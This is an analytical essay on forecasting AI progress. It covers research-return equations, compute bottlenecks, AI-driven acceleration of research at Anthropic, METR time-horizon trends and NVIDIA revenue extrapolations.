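How soon researchers find a better learning algorithm depends partly on how many of them are looking, how many experiments they can run and how hard the remaining discoveries are. Forecasters usually combine these factors in an equation borrowed from growth economics. Its projections are similar to a trend line's over a few years but can differ greatly over twenty, especially now that AI does some of the research.

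### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *R*^*λ*

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research input, which can include researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments. *θ* sets the scale. *λ* is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is positive, each further 1% improvement in efficiency takes more research than the last.

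Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *g* = *θR*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. More research raises *g*, and past success lowers it. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how *g* itself changes:

growth rate of *g* = *λ* × (growth rate of *R*) − *β* × *g*

If research input grows at a constant rate, *g* moves towards the value at which the right-hand side is zero. Above that value, ideas become harder faster than research expands, so *g* falls. Below it, *g* rises. In the steady state,

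*g* = (*λ*/*β*) × (growth rate of *R*)

The ratio *λ*/*β*, written *r* below, is the return to research. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows exactly as fast as research input.

For example, suppose researchers are the only input, their number triples every year, and *λ* and *β* are both 1. Efficiency then triples every year too. Now suppose the number of researchers still grows quickly, but by a factor of 1.73 a year instead of 3, which halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

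| Years after the change | Growth in efficiency per year | Total gain in efficiency | Gain if efficiency had kept tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2× | 2.5× | 3× |
| 3 | 1.8× | 9.4× | 27× |
| 10 | 1.73× | 485× | 59,000× |
| 20 | 1.73× | 118,000× | 3.5 billion× |

A forecast that extended the old trend would be too high by a factor of about 3 after three years and 30,000 after twenty. If the number of researchers stopped growing, efficiency would rise only 12-fold in ten years. The familiar threefold rate therefore partly reflects how fast companies have been hiring people and buying chips.

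With several inputs, the steady state depends on a weighted average of their growth rates. If researchers and experimental compute have equal weight and compute keeps tripling, the same fall in hiring cuts efficiency growth only to 2.3-fold a year.

The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model uses only experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. They applied it to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks by 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Using compute alone rules out any speed-up from AI researchers, so they present the result as conditional on AI not taking over the research.

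### How large the returns to research are

In a steady state, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research input have each tripled every year, which gives *r* = 1.

Growth in efficiency and growth in research input are both uncertain. Estimates put growth in staff at leading laboratories at two- to threefold a year and growth in chips at about 3.3-fold. If efficiency grows between twofold and tenfold a year, and research input between twofold and 3.3-fold, *r* could be from 0.6 to 3.3. Staff counts also include people who do no research, and outsiders have almost no data on how much compute the laboratories use to run AI on research tasks.

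Other industries have longer records. In the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep technologies improving at a steady rate. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the amount keeps rising in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In the best-known case, Bloom's team calculated that doubling the density of a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held steady for four decades because chipmakers kept increasing their research effort.

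Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about forty years, or about 7% a year, while transistor density grew about 35% a year (both continuously compounded). That gives an *r* of about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. Ideas can become much harder to find while more research still brings large gains in performance, so the 18-fold rise doesn't show that progress from automated research would soon slow down, although people often cite it as evidence for this. The calculation is rough, because chipmakers also gained from better equipment and software that other industries developed.

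For software, the evidence puts returns closer to 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns may exceed 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between kinds of software.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Long projections also depend on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies that minimise their costs use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, and enough of one can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research slows when either runs short. Davidson's exponent of −0.5, which he applied to tasks, corresponds to a σ of two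 thirds.

There are plausible arguments both for and against the idea that more research labour can make up for limited compute. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, run only the most promising ones and learn more from small models. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas at scale, which requires chips.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 annual observations between 2014 and 2024, although the years they list add up to 25. They measured how far the companies shifted from people to chips in response to wages rising relative to the price of compute over this period.

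In one version of the calculation, research depends on the total amount of compute. In the other, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, so a company can own far more chips than before and still run no more experiments of this kind.

| What compute provides | Estimate of σ | Rough 95% interval |
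|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.58 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

The intervals use the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same companies' records support opposite conclusions, depending on how one counts compute. The first version has somewhat better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

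The data that the second version depends on are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The error would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

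### When AI supplies the labour

In the worked example, a forecaster could project the number of researchers from hiring plans, independently of efficiency, and then use that number to project efficiency. With automation, research input also depends on efficiency, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further.

Suppose AI does all the research and its labour rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, so that *r* is above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that compute never limits progress, that *λ* is 1 and that efficiency is tripling every year at the start.

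| Return to research | Years to a 10× gain | Years to 1,000× | Years to 1 million× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 17 | 110 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

All three values lie well inside the range of 0.6 to 3.3. The first tenfold gain takes between 1.7 and 2.8 years, a difference a forecaster could easily attribute to noise, but the date of a millionfold gain varies by more than a century. In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after 4.6 years, so some limit the equation leaves out must apply before then.

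Compute changes the conditions. Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth would accelerate without limit if AI could fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips stayed fixed:

| Labour and compute | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | *r* is above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | *r* times the weight of labour is above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Ideas become easier to find (*β* is below 0) |

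If labour and compute have equal weight in the middle case, *r* must be above 2. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then already have set off an explosion.

If labour and experimental compute are complements, automation still brings a temporary gain. With Davidson's exponent, as in the earlier example, unlimited labour raises research effort at most fourfold. With *r* = 1, efficiency ends up four times higher than it would have been, which equals about 15 months of progress at the old rate. After that, efficiency growth follows growth in experimental compute, much as in the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

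In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden argued that AI progress could accelerate. They guessed that once AI can do all the research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste can make up for a shortage of chips, although taste alone makes the doublings speed up in only 38% of simulations.

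Erdil, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, and other sceptics expect AI labour and chips to be complements. AI labour would multiply, but laboratories would still have to wait for chips to test new ideas. Better algorithms would not free up enough chips either. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient method reduces the compute an experiment needs but makes the final training run more ambitious in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Laboratories could get around this limit if researchers could predict the results of large runs from small ones. A researcher who can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many. This ability makes no difference to Whitfill and Wu's conditions if it stays fixed, but AI researchers might become much better at it than people are.

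This dispute is mostly about a few years in which the number of chips hardly changes. Over twenty years, companies can use AI revenue to buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop can add to the first. A compute bottleneck is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden jump than against fast growth over decades, provided someone keeps paying for the chips.

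Some tasks may also stay with people for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as helping research both by getting more work out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. As in Davidson's model, the tasks left to people limit the gain from automating the rest. For example, The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic now that AI writes so much of the code. The 2026 model omits compute bottlenecks, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion may be too easy to meet.

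### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the line AI research is on now. They ask whether progress would speed up even if a laboratory's staff and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. With *r* for the return to research, this happens if

*r* × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

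They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. If *r* is 1, research effort must then triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same pace. A seven-point gain must therefore triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

For the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' output was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They also think the fourfold estimate is too high.

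The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues also list, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. An average over 16 points also does not show any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent figure would be at the 15% threshold. On the other hand, if staff were only twice as productive, the average would be about 4%, below both thresholds. Research input may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

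Even a loop that passes the test could stall later. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can only improve one of them. Reducing that one's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where a program can check the results. The dependence on scale that Gundlach's team found is another possible limit. However, researchers may have favoured algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

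One experiment suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. METR had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. The Decoder puts the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each further 1%. The agents found some improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones. The experiment covered only one task on a tiny model, and the next models released may find harder improvements.

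### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its automation than its competitors have, mostly its own measurements. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. AI did not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured.

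Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI rate AI's work. Even if the ratings are right, they measure AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. Research may hardly go faster if AI leads a quarter of the tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

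Other internal figures are closer to measuring speed, but they are probably too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the productivity gain. Its survey of 130 employees produced the fourfold median that Cunningham and colleagues used. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI.

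People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended larger staff surveys with different wording. Benchmarks are not a full substitute for surveys because they may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns.

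The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation that drew on about 15 interviews, data on compute and staffing, and internal test results, including those of unreleased models. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, a 1.9-fold increase in pace with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

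| Measure | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude | Anthropic | 26%, from under 1% six months earlier |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic | 8× since 2024 |
| Staff's own productivity | Anthropic's employees | 4× in a survey, 12× in later polls |
| Pace of model improvement | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9× since October 2025 |
| The same, with other companies' models included | METR | 1.4× |

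METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the increase look larger.

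METR reached its own conclusions, but it used data that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Cunningham and colleagues' paper isn't a fully separate source either, since its lead author works at METR.

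Anthropic's public risk report of August, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Anthropic and METR disagree less than their figures suggest. If 80% of METR's acceleration comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

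The speed-up was larger than some informed observers expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The post also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has passed the level its own policy calls dramatic acceleration.

The research equation shows roughly how large this change is. If training compute still grows fivefold a year and the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year, instead of threefold, for the total pace to rise 1.9-fold. A one-time increase in researchers' productivity could not sustain that. With *λ* and *β* both equal to 1 and research input otherwise still tripling, efficiency growth would fall back to about fourfold within a year because the easier ideas would be gone,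 so a lasting doubling of the total pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing.

One year of data doesn't show whether it will. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has promised the company's own analysis.

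Faster progress would make the return to research, *r*, easier to measure. If AI took over all the research when efficiency was growing 34-fold a year, and compute did not limit progress, a further thousandfold gain would take about one year with an *r* of 1.25 and about five years with an *r* of 0.8.

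## Extrapolating one overall trend

A forecaster can measure what AI systems achieve and extend that trend without estimating *r* or any other input. This replaces many assumptions about inputs with one broad assumption that the factors behind the trend will together keep producing the same growth.

### The case for projecting the total

Developers want the best system they can build with the money they have, so when one input becomes scarce, they tend to rely more on others. For example, growth in pretraining compute seems to have paused in 2025, but developers kept improving AI in other ways.

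Suppose growth in training compute falls from fivefold to threefold a year while growth in algorithmic efficiency rises from threefold to fivefold. Both sub-trends have broken, yet effective compute still grows fifteenfold a year. If inputs usually offset one another like this, the measured overall trend already reflects it, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess how strongly errors in the parts are correlated. Inputs won't offset one another when a single cause, such as a loss of investor confidence, slows them all at once.

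Extrapolating a single trend also takes fewer guesses. A straight line on a logarithmic scale has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, while Davidson's model has 66. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) prefer models with few free parameters because a few decades of yearly figures are a small sample, especially when each year's figure is close to the last.

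Researchers can also observe some overall trends fairly directly. They have to infer algorithmic efficiency, but they can measure an AI system's performance by giving it tasks and counting the successes.

### METR's original trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a professional between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 mostly software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers themselves estimated the length of 21 tasks.

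They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across 12 leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

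The trend was steady enough to persuade many readers that it described something real. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises the measure for comparing very different tasks in a common unit, human time, and calls the trend line strikingly clear.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, which is 6.5 doublings beyond o3. At 207 days per doubling, reaching that horizon from o3 would take 3.7 years, until late 2028. The published central estimate is later, in mid-2029, because o3 was ahead of the trend line. The 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

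The projected date depends only weakly on the level of the measurements. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the milestone would arrive 1.9 years later. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the models' horizons together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. They also say that their interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether it applies to real work.

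The success rate matters more, because horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same pace. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The table uses a value of *b* that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and applies the same curve to higher success rates.

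| Success rate | How much shorter the horizon is | Extra wait at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5× | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 30× | 2.8 years |
| 98% | 90× | 3.7 years |

Only the first row rests on measurements. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence.

The forecaster also has to choose which years to fit. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, a one-month horizon would probably arrive in 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend is based on only seven leading models. Measured horizons have since exceeded the long-run trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, extends both to a horizon of one working year, and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. Its ranges for those dates account only for variation in which models are in the data.

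None of these trend lines would still be meaningful if extended for twenty years. At 207 days per doubling, o3's 110-minute time horizon would grow to about 38 million working years by 2045, roughly what a million people do in their whole careers. Nobody could time a human on such a task. We can use the trend to estimate when AI might reach a horizon that people understand, but a projected level for 2045 would give us almost no information about what AI could do.

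### Five decades of papers, patents and benchmarks

Single benchmarks stop being useful once models approach a perfect score, so Douglas and Verstyuk built an index meant to run much longer by adding new benchmarks over time. They used 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code, a website that listed the best published results. When new results beat old records, the index rises by the average improvement, with more weight on benchmarks that many researchers have attempted. It rises faster when the number of new records is high relative to the number of benchmarks added in the past year.

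The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Over about five decades, the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years, while computing capacity in the United States doubled about every two. To explain the difference, Douglas and Verstyuk used a simple equation:

output = *A* × compute⁰·² × researchers⁰·⁸

The researchers took the exponents from American research firms, which spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. If compute doubles every two years and the other terms stay the same, output doubles every ten years. The equation fits papers and patents reasonably well, although the researchers applied exponents from 2017 to the whole period.

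However, the trend changed despite its long record. From 2012, patents grew about as fast as the benchmark index. Someone who extended the earlier ten-year doubling time from 2012 would have expected the number of patents a year to double by 2022. At the new rate, it would have grown 10- to 16-fold.

Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that the overall trend changed because of compute, its main input. They had assumed that AI research uses a constant share of all computing, but NVIDIA's revenue, a rough guide to AI's share, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Training compute doubled about every six months in those years. If all the compute used for AI research had grown that fast, the equation would give a 28-fold rise in output from compute alone. The index's measured rate implies a 16- to 28-fold rise.

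### The choice of total

All of these series describe the same field, but over twenty years they lead to very different places.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents, long-run rate | 10 years | 4× |
| Douglas and Verstyuk's index | 2.5–3 years | 100–260× |
| Computing capacity in the United States | 2 years | 1,000× |
| METR's time horizon | 207 days | 42 billion× |

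The rows don't contradict each other, since a doubling of papers is different from a doubling of time horizon. But none of them measures what most forecasters care about, such as the share of work AI can do. To predict the date of a milestone, a forecaster has to decide what value of the chosen measure corresponds to it. This is easier with METR's measure than with the others because people know what a month of work is.

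Even within one measure, equal steps may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. They found little difference in difficulty between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but their result suggests that the doubling time can stay constant even when the rate of improvement in AI's underlying ability changes a lot.

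The slope also depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. They think the SWE-bench time estimates are too low for the easiest problems, which would make early models look worse and progress look faster.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends checking several imperfect signals against each other, which it says matters more than finding one definitive metric. This can reveal that trends disagree, but the forecaster still has to decide which trend to believe. Scott Alexander worried that modellers with many parameters adjust them until the date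 looks reasonable. A forecaster with no parameters to adjust could do the same by choosing which trend to extrapolate.

### Erdil's revenue projection

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) objected that people who expect human-level AI within a few years were extrapolating from a vague sense of how impressive AI had become. He asked, "which trend do we extrapolate?" Extrapolating labour's share of American income, for instance, would put full automation a century or more away.

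He preferred revenue, and NVIDIA's in particular, because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI. His milestone was AI that can do all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in American wages. He multiplied this by four to get about $30 trillion for the whole world, then reduced it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when NVIDIA's yearly revenue would reach that amount.

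In the quarter to January 2025, the latest when Erdil wrote, NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion, or about $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion takes seven more doublings. Erdil considered three paths:

- With constant percentage growth, revenue gets there in 7 to 8 years.
- With linear growth of $20 billion in annualized revenue each quarter, the pace he saw since early 2023, it takes about 250 years.
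- If the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, it takes a few decades.

He found the third path most plausible, and it supports his median of about 20 years. His main precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

On this path, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. All seven doublings take 26 years if the first takes a year, or about 20 years if it takes nine months. The next table keeps the first doubling at one year and varies the slowdown.

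| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50%, as in linear growth | 127 |

Erdil said that the exact figure affects the date, but that any slowdown would still put automation several decades away. The table doesn't support that, because a 10% fall adds only three years and a 20% fall gives 15 years in total. His conclusion holds only if the slowdown is close to the one he chose by judgement.

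A slowdown also makes the choice of threshold matter more. The true threshold might be lower, since AI could do the work for much less than people's wages. Halving it to $10 trillion removes one doubling, so the trend reaches it a year sooner if growth is constant, but 8.5 years sooner on the 30% path, where the last doubling is the slowest.

Although Erdil advocates extrapolating the revenue trend, he used separate inputs to check it. He extended the trend in chip price-performance for 20 years and assumed that the world would spend $10 trillion a year on computing. That spending would buy about ten times the computing power he estimated for all human brains combined, which he took as support for his date.

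### NVIDIA's revenue since 2025

NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, an annual rate of $463 billion. The table compares this rate with Erdil's paths, starting all of them from January 2025.

| Path | Annualized revenue in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constant growth, $20 trillion in 7–8 years | $450–530 billion |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling, first doubling takes a year | $450 billion |
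| Linear growth | $300 billion |
| Actual | $463 billion |

The linear path was clearly too pessimistic, as Erdil had expected. Revenue rose by $78 billion on an annualized basis in the latest quarter, almost four times the pace he had measured. The other two paths are still too close to tell apart by revenue level, because revenue has doubled only about one and a half times.

The growth rate is better evidence, and so far it fits the extrapolated trend better than the forecast of a slowdown. Under that forecast, the growth rate should have fallen by about 30% by now. Instead, revenue in January 2025 was 78% higher than a year earlier, and the increase was 73% in NVIDIA's results for January 2026 and 103% in October. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, which would be 91% more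 than a year earlier.

This is weak evidence about 2045. In Erdil's own precedent, internet revenue doubled for ten years before it slowed, so two good years would not have shown that a slowdown was coming. Revenue of $20 trillion would also be about a fifth of the world's present output, and companies can't pay that much for chips unless AI earns it back.

Fast revenue growth also doesn't show that AI is automating remote work at the same pace. Companies buy chips in the hope of future sales, and NVIDIA's revenue includes a gross margin of about 75%, which could shrink if competitors catch up. Erdil noted that the AI industry's revenue per chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, staying at around $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent. If so, the growth he was extrapolating came almost entirely from buying more chips.

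### Time horizons and compute

METR's trend may depend on compute in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues warned in their original paper that slower growth in compute could slow the trend. The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent speed-up came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, which developers quickly scaled up until it used about as much compute as pretraining. If so, the long-run trend has moved forward by less than a year and its slope has not changed. The time-horizon chart looks the same for the first few years whether the cause of a speed-up is temporary or lasting.

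Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how much the trend depends on compute. They made three assumptions:

1. Time horizon depends only on effective compute.
2. Experimental compute is the only input to the research equation, so in the steady state efficiency grows *r* times as fast as experimental compute.
3. Training and experiments each use a constant share of the company's research compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*.

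Let *η* be the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Then

growth rate of horizon = *η* × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of efficiency)

and, using the other two assumptions,

growth rate of horizon = *η* × (1 + *r*) × *g*

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If *r* was constant too, *η* must also have been constant, since nothing else in the equation could have changed. If *η* and *r* stay the same, halving *g* halves the growth of time horizons.

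Whitfill and colleagues put *η* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r*. At these values, a 1% rise in research compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.89%. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would double about every 7 months. If it grew only twofold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

The historical data alone can't establish this. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues get the causal claim from their equations, so they looked for separate evidence that *η* is constant.

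The researchers used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but were built with nearly the same methods. If *η* is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. METR's tests were not available for most of these models, so the researchers estimated horizons from other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than usual.

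Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The fit covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for this, the share explained rose to 94.9%. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

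The check also covers only part of the theory. With *r* at 0.95, about half of the predicted slowdown comes from slower gains in efficiency, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't test that half. If efficiency kept growing at its old rate, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by only about a quarter.

### The forecast for slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute using OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that chips would keep improving at the past rate. The slower growth in those projections after about 2028 delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

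A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings beyond that point arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives three and a half years late. This is also why the delay at 80% reliability is seven years, since the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow when compute growth slows.

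A forecaster who looked only at the time-horizon chart would have had no reason to expect any of this. The line was straight partly because compute had grown steadily, and the chart didn't show that OpenAI planned to slow that growth. But to estimate the effect of the plan, Whitfill and colleagues had to assume that *η*, *r* and the division of compute between training and experiments would stay the same after 2025. They had checked the assumption about *η* on two families of models. They also had to take OpenAI's projection as given, and AI companies have changed their spending plans within months.

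Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result only slightly if the slowdown doesn't affect hiring. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

A small bend in the relationship between compute and time horizon matters much more. When Whitfill and colleagues let *η* decline as compute grows, their equation explained 97.2% of the variation, compared with 94.9% for a constant *η*. An extra parameter almost always improves the fit a little, so this is only weak evidence of a bend. But with a declining *η*, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

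## Testing whether a relationship is stable

The two versions of Whitfill and colleagues' equation fit past data almost equally well but give very different delays, so a good fit is weak evidence that a relationship will last. Forecasters can test a relationship more strictly by applying a method to older data and checking whether it predicts recent data, searching for a date when a trend changed, estimating the same rate over different periods, or publishing a prediction and later comparing it with what happened.

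### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

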